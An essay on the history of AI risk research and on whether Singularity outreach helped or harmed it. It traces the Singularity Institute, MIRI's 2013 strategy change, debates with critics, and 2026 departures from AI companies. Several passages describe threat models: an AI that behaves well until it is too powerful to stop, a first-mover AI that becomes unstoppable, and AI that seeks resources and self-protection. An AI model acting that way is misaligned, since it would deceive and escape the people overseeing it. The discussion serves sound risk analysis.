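# Does public outreach on transhumanism and the Singularity help or harm research on AI risk?

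## How AI risk research grew out of the transhumanist movement

AI risk researchers study how very capable artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe and how people might build it safely. In the 2000s few people took the subject seriously, and most of those who did came from transhumanist circles, where they also discussed life extension, brain implants and copying minds into computers. Some wanted to spread their ideas widely through conferences, websites and the press. Others thought that nearly all the effort should go to a small group of researchers, or that publicity would make matters worse. This disagreement continued after those circles faded. The best-known group in the field cut its outreach in 2013 and resumed it in 2023 and 2024.

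Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits such as ageing, disease and ordinary intelligence. Many transhumanists came to think that a machine cleverer than any person would determine what happened with the other technologies, because it could take over the remaining research. They called its arrival the Singularity, a predicted point at which smarter-than-human intelligence changes the world faster than people can foresee. The word comes from physics, where it describes a point at which existing theory breaks down, such as the centre of a black hole.

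The reasoning behind AI risk research is older than the transhumanist movement. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and the term now means a process in which an AI improves itself and each improvement makes the next one easier. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he had already written that the result might be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people.

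Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the idea of the Singularity in a 1993 article, where he expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil took up Vinge's term in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* describes as very positive about what machines with such intelligence would bring.

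In this early period, "Friendly AI" meant a very capable AI built so that its goals are good for people. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out design features meant to produce one. Researchers now call this problem alignment.

### From hurrying the Singularity to fearing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist born in 1979, did more than anyone to turn the worry into a research programme, though at first he wanted the machine built as soon as possible. In March 1999 he started a mailing list for "Singularitarians". The announcement sent to other transhumanists, *LIST: Singularitarians*, described them as people who meant to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed building a "seed AI" by 2010, and preferably by 2005. This program would start out less intelligent than a person but be able to redesign itself.

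He was in a hurry mainly because he thought nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. He believed a superintelligence had to arrive first to prevent this. He also had a philosophical reason to hurry, an argument from 1997 that he later reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. The argument was that people had failed to discover what gives life meaning, so they needed a superintelligence to find out, and if nothing had meaning, building one was no worse than doing anything else. He assumed that whatever such a mind concluded it ought to do would also be right in the human sense.

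Yudkowsky and two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000. Its official mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to tax filings quoted in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The Institute aimed for Friendly AI from the start but expressed little alarm about the risks. In the April 2001 announcement *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky wrote that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity". He added that the Institute was beginning to press the case for Friendly AI on other AI projects, which was one of its first attempts at outreach about safety.

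In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky recalled that Friendly AI in 2001 was a contingency plan, added to a strategy he had formed without it. He still wanted to start coding as soon as the money came in. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) describes how he changed his mind in late 2002, when he finally asked what his earlier designs would have done if anyone had run them and concluded that they would have killed people. He decided that he was not ready to write code, and that being the most careful project in the field would not be enough, because even that project could make a fatal mistake. This is his own recollection, written six years later, and the Institute's public language took longer to change. In April 2004 its website, as copied in the blog post *The Singularity Institute* (2004), still described a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity".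 The word "safe" was added to the official mission in 2007.

By the end of the decade, the Institute had a short statement of the danger. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argued that an AI could endanger people without the hatred that drives robot rebellions in films. People need scarce resources to survive, and an AI pursuing almost any goal may have another use for them. Such an AI might also behave well until it was too powerful to stop. They expected the change to be fast, because plenty of computer hardware might already exist when someone found the right software. They also argued that programmers could not simply write down a list of good values, because human values are too complicated to identify by introspection. None of these arguments requires a belief in transhumanism, although the paper still used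 the phrase "a positive Singularity".

### What the outreach consisted of

The Institute first spoke to people who were already partly convinced. In 2004 it appointed an executive director, Tyler Emerson, and a volunteer advocacy director, Michael Anissimov. It sponsored TransVision, the World Transhumanist Association's yearly conference, in 2004 and in Caracas in 2005. In 2005 it also gave talks at Stanford University, at a life-extension conference and at the Terasem Foundation.

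The Institute's largest public effort was the Singularity Summit, held every year from 2006 to 2012. The first took place at Stanford on 13 May 2006, with free admission and about 1,800 seats, according to an events calendar entry, *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (michaelroyames, 2006). In a correction that appears in Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, Emerson said that a Stanford academic programme had organised the event, and that the Institute, Kurzweil's website and the Stanford Transhumanist Association were co-sponsors. The Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later named itself, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel as the Summit's founders.

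According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the conference regularly drew more than 800 people, with about 25 speakers over two days. It stayed in the San Francisco Bay Area until 2008 and then alternated with New York. Kurzweil spoke often, as did working scientists and engineers such as Peter Norvig, an AI researcher, and Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's work on self-driving cars. The first Summit even included Bill McKibben, a writer who wanted to prohibit the whole family of new technologies.

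The 2006 press release, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, presented the event as "a public discussion of these important questions about our future". The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) gave more practical reasons for holding the Summit: it spread the core message, had begun to make a profit, and sometimes brought in new researchers. But of the 24 sessions that MIRI lists for 2011, only Yudkowsky's talk on open problems mentions Friendly AI in its title. Other sessions covered regenerative medicine, a Russian project for immortality by 2045, and the causes of slow economic growth, and a champion of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* spoke about computers that "think". Titles are a rough guide, and several other speakers may well have discussed risk, but someone who attended both days would have heard far more about the future in general than about how to make AI safe.

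Yudkowsky set up the community blog Less Wrong in February 2009, after writing for some years on Overcoming Bias, a blog started by the economist Robin Hanson. On Less Wrong he wrote mostly about how to reason well, including how to weigh evidence, how to notice one's own biases and what it means to change one's mind. By August 2011 the Institute counted over 100,000 visitors a month and local groups in more than two dozen places. Interviews, introductory videos and technical papers appeared alongside the blog, as did *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial novel begun in 2010 in which Yudkowsky rewrote the Harry Potter story around scientific reasoning.

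These efforts differ in their message and audience. Direct outreach tells people about the risk from advanced AI itself, as Yudkowsky's Summit talks did. Indirect outreach spreads ideas that prepare people for the argument, such as careful reasoning or effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence to find out how to do the most good. The case for indirect outreach is based on inferential distance, the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener believes and the conclusion. A newcomer must accept that machines could outthink people, that they could improve themselves, that they would not behave well by default, and that work done decades early could help. Someone who doubts any one of these claims is likely to reject the whole argument.

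Elite outreach is aimed at a few scientists, donors or officials, and mass outreach at the general public. In the 2011 plan, the Institute meant to do both, by visiting universities and mathematics olympiads to find researchers and by seeking coverage on National Public Radio and the technology site Gizmodo. The Harry Potter novel was indirect mass outreach, whereas a private talk with a professor about Friendly AI would be direct elite outreach.

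Several kinds of outreach together interested an early outsider, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He wrote in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that all he knew of the subject came from reading Less Wrong and Overcoming Bias and from talking to the Institute's president, Michael Vassar. He had come to believe that the risks were enormous and deserved serious discussion, and he planned to attend that year's Summit, but he thought the Institute was not a strong choice for a donor.

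### Enthusiasm and warning in the same package

Enthusiasm for the Singularity and warnings about AI carry nearly opposite advice about speed. Audiences often heard both from the same people on the same stage, and mixed them up. In April 2006 a reader called Kip complained, in the comments at Fight Aging!, that the Institute's members seemed far too confident that the Singularity would turn out well. A defender answered that everyone involved was "horribly afraid" of a disaster. Kip asked why, in that case, the Institute seemed so set on making this dreadful event happen. When Emerson protested that Kip had misunderstood the Institute's intent, Kip copied out passages from its website, including its aim "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity in order to hasten its human benefits".

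Emerson replied that some of the site was four or five years out of date, and suggested reading "Friendly AI" wherever it said "singularity". He said somebody would probably build a self-improving AI some day, and having more good minds work on Friendly AI would improve the chances of a good outcome. Kip agreed that somebody probably would, but objected that the passages contained no "if it proves safe". He also asked why the Institute, if it expected a disaster, would not try to delay it, even by a day. Emerson thanked him for the discussion but did not answer the question. Trying to make an AI safe because somebody will build it anyway is a coherent aim, but a visitor to the website in 2006 would have had trouble finding it there. Professional writers were confused too. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the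 journalist recalled that a 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because the journalist had taken him for a disciple of Kurzweil.

This confusion matters when judging outreach. If a programmer left a Summit determined to build a thinking machine, Kurzweil's optimism, Yudkowsky's warning, or both may be to blame. Each case would offer a different lesson for someone planning a campaign about AI risk today.

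### Three positions and five routes

One view is that outreach has little value compared with research. This view fits well with a belief in the first-mover effect, where the outcome depends mainly on whichever AI first crosses some threshold of ability. If so, the builders of that AI need to know how to make it safe, and attracting many sympathetic listeners adds little to their knowledge. Yudkowsky's plans had moved in this direction by the end of 2000. His original plan needed many supporters because it called for an open-source project and a whole AI industry. He needed far fewer once he came to think that a private research team could design the seed AI.

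A second position is that outreach is dangerous. In *The Plan to Singularity*, the danger was that outreach would provoke opposition. Yudkowsky wanted rich backers in Silicon Valley and sympathetic programmers, with "no interference from politicians, no fad television programs about the Singularity". After he changed his mind, the more troubling possibility was that listeners would like the idea too much. Drawing attention to an idea can cause harm because someone may then use it dangerously. This is called an attention hazard, and the claim that a machine could become more powerful than any government is an obvious candidate.

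The third position is that research depends on public understanding. Three days before the first Summit, Bill Hibbard, who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, objected that no speaker seemed likely to call for government regulation of intelligent machines (Hibbard, 2006, *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*). He thought that regulation would work only with the support of a broad public movement, like those for the environment and consumer safety, and that the Summits should help to educate the public. He suggested James Hughes as a speaker, and Hughes spoke the next year. The Institute doubted that a restrictive treaty could be enforced, but it agreed that public understanding matters. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that society as a whole must navigate major technological risks, and that success requires it to "understand and respond to scientific evidence".

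Outreach can act on the research by five routes, and by each of them it can help or harm:

- **Recruits.** It may bring in people able to do the work, or many who are merely interested and take up the time of those who can.
- **Money.** Donors must hear of a problem before they pay for work on it. Yudkowsky expected from the beginning that most of the funds would come from a few wealthy people, which favours elite outreach.
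- **Credibility.** Well-known speakers may lend the subject respectability, while talk of immortality may drive scientists away.
- **The race to build AI.** Warnings may make developers more careful, or may persuade ambitious people that the prize is real and within reach.
- **Policy.** Public concern may lead to useful laws, to clumsy ones, or to none.

Every route should be judged by its counterfactual effect, the difference outreach made compared with what would have happened without it. Yudkowsky raised this difficulty himself in *The Plan to Singularity*, where he wrote that the Singularity was such a powerful idea that someone else would spread it if his own group did not.

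## The argument for putting everything into a few research teams

The value of outreach depends on how many people must act before AI is safe. If most developers must take precautions, somebody has to persuade them, but if a single careful project can settle the outcome for everyone, its staff and money matter far more than public opinion. The fullest early case for relying on such a project is *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks. His draft (Yudkowsky, 2006) is dated 31 August 2006, less than four months after the first Singularity Summit, when the Singularity Institute was still expanding its outreach.

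### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

Yudkowsky sorted plans for reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy, which he thought impossible, fails if even one person or small group refuses. A majoritarian strategy works only if most of the relevant people or states take part, as with a law or a treaty. A local strategy works if one group gathers enough talent, will and money for one task.

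Yudkowsky did not rule out majoritarian strategies, but he thought people underestimated how hard they are. Someone has to build a movement from nothing, get it recognised in public policy and then defeat its opponents, which takes decades and some luck. Historians write mostly about the movements that succeeded, so the odds look better than they are. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard too, but he thought it "vastly easier" than pushing through a global political change.

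He applied the same scheme to the pace of technology. Speeding up a good technology is a local task, slowing down a dangerous one requires a majority, and halting it usually requires unanimity. On this view, a campaign to stop AI was close to hopeless, but a small group could pay researchers to solve Friendly AI sooner.

An easier plan may still be the wrong one, and Yudkowsky thought the right plan depended on how much damage or good a single AI could do. Suppose no single AI can cause a global catastrophe, and well-behaved AIs can hold off a few bad ones. This would resemble human society before nuclear and biological weapons, when most people cooperated and the rest could do only limited harm. A majoritarian strategy suits that world. Laws could punish researchers whose AIs cause damage or require researchers to report their safety methods, and researchers would copy whatever worked. In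 a worse case, a single AI can destroy humanity and no friendly AI can stop people from building one AI after another. Yudkowsky compared this to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up.

He thought a third case, the first-mover effect, was the most likely. The first AI to cross a decisive threshold, perhaps the start of an intelligence explosion, could become too strong for anyone to stop before a rival caught up. In his example, an AI that could predict how proteins fold might design molecular machines, have them made to order, and have working nanotechnology about a week later. People would have no time to respond if the AI was hostile, but a friendly one could protect them from whatever came next. As a precedent, he cited humans, who got only slightly ahead of chimpanzees and ended up with all the technology.

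If the first mover decides everything, only one group needs to get Friendly AI right, and only once. But it has to succeed on its first attempt, before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard. Yudkowsky therefore concluded that the first AI must be Friendly. In principle, the group could achieve this without persuading anyone else, although the technical problem would be extremely difficult.

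He thought it more likely than not that intelligence would jump in this way, but he wanted a plan that would still be useful if it didn't. If AI improved gradually, he wrote, it should be possible to switch to making most AIs Friendly, and the earlier technical work would still help. But a plan designed for slow growth would fail disastrously if growth were fast.

This fallback works better for the research than for the politics. Yudkowsky himself says that a movement takes decades to build. If a group ignores the public and learns in the twentieth year that AI is arriving gradually, it will still have its theorems, but no movement and perhaps no time to start one.

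### Which premises matter

The chapter is about what kind of strategy to prefer. To conclude that nearly all the available money and people should go to a few research teams, one has to accept roughly five claims:

1. The first AI to cross some threshold can decide the outcome for everyone.
2. A small group can find out in time how to make that AI safe.
3. The group will build that AI itself, or whoever does build it will use the group's work.
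4. Paying for such a group is easier than changing world politics.
5. More publicity would add little to the group's money or talent.

The conclusion does not depend on the claim about politics. Even if a worldwide law were easy to pass and most people obeyed it, it would fail if one lawbreaker could cause the catastrophe. The conclusion does depend on the claim that safety is solvable, but the case for a broad research field depends on it equally, so that claim gives no reason to prefer a small team.

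The argument depends on the first-mover effect. Without it, safety depends on what most developers do, so someone has to reach them. The argument also fails if the builders of the first AI never use the team's work. Without the claim about publicity, the argument supports putting most effort into research, but not all of it. That claim is the easiest of the five to check against experience.

People close to the Institute disputed the first-mover effect from the start. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about it at length on their shared blog in 2008, and Hanson still disagreed in 2014, according to a wiki article, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He found it plausible that machines would eventually beat people at nearly every mental task, but he did not accept a "local explosion", in which one project using a tiny share of the world's resources takes a machine from feeble to overwhelming within weeks.

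Sympathetic researchers were divided too. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, the opening post of a 2012 series on Less Wrong, listed "raising awareness of safety concerns" and "forming a Friendly AI team" as alternatives to compare. In the comments, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which studied threats to civilisation, reported that colleagues there gave each step of the argument, including the sudden jump, a probability between 20 and 80 percent, which came to about 10 to 20 percent for all the steps together. A risk that large deserves a great deal of work, but anyone who gives the sudden jump a 50 percent chance also has reason to prepare for a gradual arrival, in which public understanding would matter much more.

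### MIRI's change of strategy in 2013

The Institute moved towards a pure research team in the year it became MIRI. It had also been training people in rationality and running the Summit. It moved the training to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and Singularity University, a Californian education company, acquired the Summit. In *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, MIRI (2013) gave two reasons for cutting outreach. It was not clear that additional outreach had much value, and FHI at Oxford and a new centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge had begun to do more of it, with a prestige that MIRI could not match.

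Neither reason depends on a first-mover effect. Someone who thought outreach was essential could have made the same decision, as long as Oxford and Cambridge handled it. MIRI doubted the value of spending more of its own money on outreach, but it said its past efforts had brought its mission to thousands of people and substantially enlarged its networks.

MIRI put the effort it saved into the mathematics of Friendly AI. It explained that good research on strategy or philosophy was hard to buy because few people had the necessary knowledge and analytic ability. Yudkowsky had done more of the technical work than anyone else, which gave MIRI an advantage in that area. Mathematical research was also easier to bring into universities. Readers of a paper on AI strategy have to accept several disputed assumptions about minds and machines, whereas a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem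 without believing that it matters to the world. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, read and commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI's posting it on its blog.

This was a form of elite outreach, although MIRI did not call it that. A good open problem avoids the inferential distance because a mathematician can work on it without first following the arguments that led to it. The drawback is that someone who joins because the problem is interesting may leave for a more interesting one.

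MIRI relied mainly on research workshops. The first, in November 2012, brought together four people and produced a new way of assigning probabilities to statements about truth, which partly gets around a limit that the logician Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s. The second had twelve participants, but MIRI expected later ones to have four to eight and to cost only about $5,000 each. It preferred workshops to hiring because it could try out different formats and people cheaply before committing to salaries.

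### An illustrative comparison

A simple calculation shows what MIRI had to guess. Suppose a group has $50,000 and a workshop costs $5,000. Every figure except the workshop cost is invented for illustration. The group can hold ten workshops, and if half of them yield one useful result each, it gets five results. Or it can spend the money, mostly in staff time, on one large public event. The event produces no results directly, but it may bring in researchers who would not otherwise have come. Suppose each of them produces one useful result every two years until further results would come too late to matter.

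| Extra researchers from the event | Results if 20 years remain | Results if 4 years remain |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 2 |
| One for every two events | 5 | 1 |
| One for every four events | 2.5 | 0.5 |

With twenty years left, the event beats the workshops if it brings in an average of more than half an extra researcher each time it runs, but with four years left, it would have to bring in more than two and a half. Someone who expects a sudden jump soon should therefore require outreach to recruit many more researchers per event than someone who expects a slow approach, even if they agree about everything else.

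The number of extra researchers an event produces is so uncertain that it decides the comparison. MIRI knew what a workshop cost and could see the results within weeks. An event might produce no researchers or several, but it could take years to find out, and by then it would be hard to tell who would have entered the field anyway. The calculation also leaves out any attendees who go on to build AI, who would count against the event. However, ten workshops require enough able mathematicians to fill them. Once the organisers have invited everyone they know, the next workshop produces less, and finding new people becomes part of the cost of research.

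### The October 2013 conversation

Three of MIRI's critics put their case in person to Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, on 27 October 2013 (MIRI, 2014). The critics were Karnofsky of GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. MIRI edited and paraphrased the transcript before publishing it, so the wording is not always what people said. Karnofsky opened by admitting that he, Steinhardt and Amodei often told one another that MIRI's strategy was bad, without really knowing what it was.

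In the transcript from MIRI, Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, "so our mission: just go do it". He had little hope of approaching a project thirty years later, when it was on the verge of destroying the world, and handing over results that would make its AI safe. He thought the builders would have to have worked with safety in mind from the start. MIRI was therefore gathering people to do the research themselves rather than to influence others. He said the work need not happen "in MIRI's basement", but the project would have to be far more concerned about safety than any that existed.

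Steinhardt saw a drawback in this. He described a sliding scale on which more technical work on safety lets developers add it later in a project. Building safety in from the beginning requires the least technical work, but "at the cost of much more outreach".

If a safety method works on a finished AI, only that AI's owners need to be persuaded to use it, shortly before they switch it on. A method that has to shape the whole design must reach every serious project before the design begins, when nobody knows which project will come first. Yudkowsky's belief that safety could not be added later was one of his reasons for concentrating on research, but it makes outreach more urgent unless the safety team builds the first AI itself. He was once willing for his own team to do that. "Someone has to do it," he said in a 2011 video about building a Friendly AI. "'Someone' is us." By 2013 MIRI had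 softened this position. Its new bylaws listed research and raising awareness among its purposes, and provided for building such an AI only "as necessary".

Karnofsky thought the problem was too big for any team Yudkowsky could train, and that it had to become an academic field, like string theory, with many brilliant people working independently. He also expected later researchers to have better tools, because they could test their ideas on more advanced AI instead of relying on pure theory. Muehlhauser said it was quite reasonable to doubt that a small team at a nonprofit could solve Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AI of some kind.

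Yudkowsky replied that he would like the idea of a large field much better if he could picture humanity surviving it. He did not see how everyone could know how to build a Friendly AI without somebody having known five years earlier how to build an unfriendly one. He estimated that giving the AI the right goals was only a tenth of the work, and that the rest was building an AI to an unusually rigorous standard. Publishing that work would teach readers how to build AI in general. This is a technical form of attention hazard, and a better argument for secrecy than the claim that academics would be no use.

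Karnofsky thought that people had often become serious and cooperative once they recognised a technology as dangerous, and that governments had sometimes taken control of it. Yudkowsky thought governments understood that biotechnology was dangerous but could not follow the case about nanotechnology, and would find AI "just beyond them". He was too pessimistic about their ability to understand the danger of AI. In the autumn of 2026 the UN Security Council met to discuss the risks of AI, and Amodei, by then the head of the AI company Anthropic, was among those who addressed it. It is still unclear whether governments will do what is necessary.

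Amodei's sharpest objection was to Yudkowsky's evidence. When the visitors asked what he could do that good academics could not, Yudkowsky answered that people invented theories of Friendly AI and then failed to attack them the way a computer security expert would. Amodei pointed out that this was circular. Hardly any able academics had worked on Friendly AI, so their poor showing could not prove that they lacked a rare skill. He asked for an example from another field. Karnofsky added that newcomers often say foolish things about a subject until it gains some standing, and then get much smarter.

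Yudkowsky said that he trusted what he observed more than any theory about it, and that he would be happy to be proved wrong. He gave no example. His observation was probably accurate in 2013, but it is a weak reason for keeping the field small. How well people do after an afternoon on a problem does not show how well they would do after five years, and outreach is one way to get them to work on it that long.

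Amodei also thought that MIRI made recruitment too hard. He said that if it explained in plain English why the problem mattered, clever people would work out the mathematics. Yudkowsky expected to have to do perhaps half of the research on a problem just to state it well enough for others to join in. They disagreed about what stops researchers from contributing. MIRI could have tested this with few resources by writing up one problem each way, though Yudkowsky objected that even a test would use some resources.

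One exchange shows what a small group can miss. Yudkowsky remarked that neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn from examples, were still around, "but they lost, right?" Steinhardt, visiting from a computer science department, told him they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky then distinguished the newer kind from the older ones he had in mind, and the two largely agreed. But he had needed a visitor to correct him about the technology that most of today's advanced AI grew out of.

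The two sides disagreed less than it seemed. Muehlhauser said that he spent much of his working day engaging academics, and Yudkowsky had just lectured at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By the end they were arguing mainly about whether to approach mathematicians or people who worked on AI, and how much to discuss in the open. In a follow-up talk with Muehlhauser, which MIRI (2014) summarised, Steinhardt said he had come to think that differences of culture and communication were a bigger obstacle than inferential distance. He would start with badly engineered software and society's growing reliance on autonomous systems, and would not mention an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser had once drafted a paper that took this approach, but said that it did not excite some people.

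### Wei Dai's case against the small team

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, had been arguing with the Institute since 2004, when he suggested that it might achieve more by spending more on publicising the dangers of AI and looking into ways of raising human intelligence. In 2025 he reopened the debate, arguing that MIRI's plan around 2013 was bad even given what people knew at the time, before MIRI lost confidence in its research. The usual defence of the plan is that nobody yet knew how hard the problem was, so a small team was worth trying in case it proved easy.

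He worried most about mistakes that a team cannot see. Some safety problems are hard to recognise as problems, and a few people who share assumptions will easily miss them. Yudkowsky's plan also depended on difficult philosophy, including what it means for an action to be good. Wei Dai had once asked him how anyone would catch his errors if he was the only philosopher on the team.

Wei Dai used the history of cryptography, the science of secure codes, to argue that a team could miss serious errors even if it checked its work repeatedly. Cryptographers have published systems with mathematical proofs of their security, which the whole research community could examine. People used some of these systems widely for years before anyone found that a proof relied on a false assumption, for example about what an attacker could do. Cryptography is simpler and far better understood than AI safety, and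 its reviewers have strong incentives to publish any flaws they find. A small team working in a hurry and in secret would have none of these protections.

He also objected that the team would lack legitimacy, because it would expose everyone to a risk that most people had never accepted and put a handful of its members in a position to seize enormous power. He knew of no written plan for how the team would make such decisions fairly. He thought MIRI's ambition to build the AI itself had made it harder for advocates of a pause to get attention and money. One commenter found this last claim plausible but rightly asked for examples.

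Some of the argument was about what MIRI had intended. After a discussion with the commenters habryka and jessicata, Wei Dai revised his description of the plan, replacing an AI to "take over the world" with a "world-altering" AI. The milder phrase fits the 2013 bylaws better.

The fullest reply came from a commenter who had not been in the field at the time and who called the comment a quarter devil's advocacy. The commenter argued that Wei Dai had treated two decisions as one, since MIRI could have tried to build a Friendly AI without talking loudly about the danger, or the reverse. The commenter also doubted that a larger, more democratic project, such as an international laboratory modelled on the physics centre CERN, would do better. Its procedures would be fairer, but it would still have to settle the ethical questions somehow, and it would still overlook the hidden problems and give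 a few people great power.

Another commenter, who had signed a public statement against building superintelligence, thought that nobody should build such an AI, but that if somebody was going to do so anyway, it might be right for a careful team with a real solution to go first. The commenter also said that the comparison with cryptography proves too much. Amateurs often trust insecure codes they made themselves, but experts can still build systems that are probably secure, as long as they state which assumptions and attacks the guarantee covers.

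Wei Dai said he would be more comfortable if thousands of first-rate researchers examined a design over years or decades, in an open process like the one the US government uses to choose cryptographic standards. MIRI's plan depended on speed and secrecy, so it could not have included such a review. He also didn't trust the argument for going first, since people tend to believe that they are careful and their rivals are reckless.

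Wei Dai's argument about checking is the stronger one in this exchange. Outsiders found the flaws in those cryptographic proofs because they could read the proofs. But they found them only years later, and if there is a first-mover effect in AI, there may not be that much time. His comparison therefore supports slowing AI down at least as strongly as it supports widening the team, and slowing AI down requires the support of majorities.

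### A few teams in 2026

The small group of 2013 was a nonprofit with little money and no AI of its own. By 2026 much of the safety work took place inside a few companies that build the most capable systems. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces this change back to the early 2010s, when companies such as DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, offered researchers time, resources and prestige that universities could not. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders could not look inside the finished models. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models, although some employees report having little more access than academics.

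This arrangement partly answers Steinhardt's objection. Safety researchers at a leading company share an office with the builders, so they do not have to find them and win them over. If the first-mover effect is real, safety work done there is the most likely to reach the AI that matters.

But they do not decide what the company publishes or when it releases a model. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for anything unflattering. The employee said that most of their comments concerned appearances, and that researchers avoided projects they expected the reviewers to block. Another former researcher there said that the company held claims about how good AI would be to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. These are two people's accounts of one company. If they are typical, Wei Dai's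 complaint about secret teams applies more strongly to the companies than it ever did to MIRI, because the companies can build what they design.

The independent groups are not very independent of one another, because many of them depend on a small circle of donors connected with effective altruism. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving, had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Researchers and funders live in the same few cities and often share homes and friends. Transformer, whose main funder is also Coefficient Giving, warned that people in such a setting may mistake groupthink for truth. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks this has already happened with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model's inner parts compute its answers. He called the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and blamed the preferences of Anthropic's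 leaders and allied donors.

Some people inside the companies came to doubt the arrangement in 2026. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, an organisation that tests AI companies' systems for danger. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would be too damaging. He still expected something like an intelligence explosion, and thought progress might go from fast to uncontrollable if the companies built an AI that could improve itself. So a person can accept much of Yudkowsky's 2008 picture and still conclude that the teams closest to the first AI are the wrong place to be. Benton published the essay on 11 September, after another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, prompted it by resigning earlier that week with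 a public warning. Others had left AI companies in a similar way before. But in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reported that this time important staff members who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural network research, published an open letter in Transformer telling researchers still at the leading companies that they should leave if they truly put safety first (Bengio, 2026). He argued that safety work there was not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with the main goal of releasing the next model. He rejected the claim that each company must win because its rivals would behave worse. He also admitted there were real reasons to stay, above all access to information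 and resources that the public does not have.

Whether a researcher should leave an AI company depends on what difference staying would make. If researchers inside can still change how the company trains its models, every departure makes the first AI a little more dangerous, and the company may hire someone less worried. If commercial pressure overrides them, they lose little by leaving, and their departure may make the company less respectable. Bengio's letter offers more argument than evidence on this point, and he has an interest in the answer because he is recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025.

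LawZero is a local strategy. It aims to build AI that is safe by design, and Bengio describes it as running its own race. In October 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it, twice the sum Yudkowsky had given as an example of what would be hard but possible to raise. Unlike the team Wei Dai feared, it has elected governments among its backers. Bengio wrote that it lacks people and time. His letter may bring it people, but it will have more time only if the companies slow down or governments make them.

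## Whom futurist outreach attracted, and how many became useful

Bengio addressed his letter to people who already had the skills and knew the arguments. The Singularity Institute had hardly any such readers in 2000, so it had to find its researchers and donors among strangers. To become useful, a stranger has to hear of the idea, understand the argument, and stay interested long enough to do research or give money.

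Most people drop out at each step, and the losses multiply. Suppose a tenth of the 800 people at a Singularity Summit understood the argument about AI risk, a tenth of those stayed in touch, and a tenth of those went on to contribute. Each Summit would then have produced an average of 0.8 contributors. Doubling either the audience or the share who understood the argument would double that number.

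An event's subject also determines who attends. A conference on the Singularity attracts people who enjoy thinking about future technology. If that enjoyment has little to do with the ability to follow a long argument, the later filters will remove nearly everyone, however many people come.

### Interest in technology and the ability to reason

In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Luke Muehlhauser recalled that Yudkowsky had spent the early years appealing directly to people about the danger of AI. This attracted some helpful people, but Muehlhauser came to think it had selected listeners for "interest in future technology" rather than for being "able to reason well".

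Yudkowsky told this audience that a machine can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis), and that nearly every goal gives a machine a reason to gather resources and protect itself. The replies to these and other basic arguments sounded like free association, so he wrote the Sequences, a long series of blog posts about reasoning, and then the Harry Potter novel. Both attracted people who wanted to think better, and in Muehlhauser's experience these readers were more likely to do something useful when they later heard the case for AI research.

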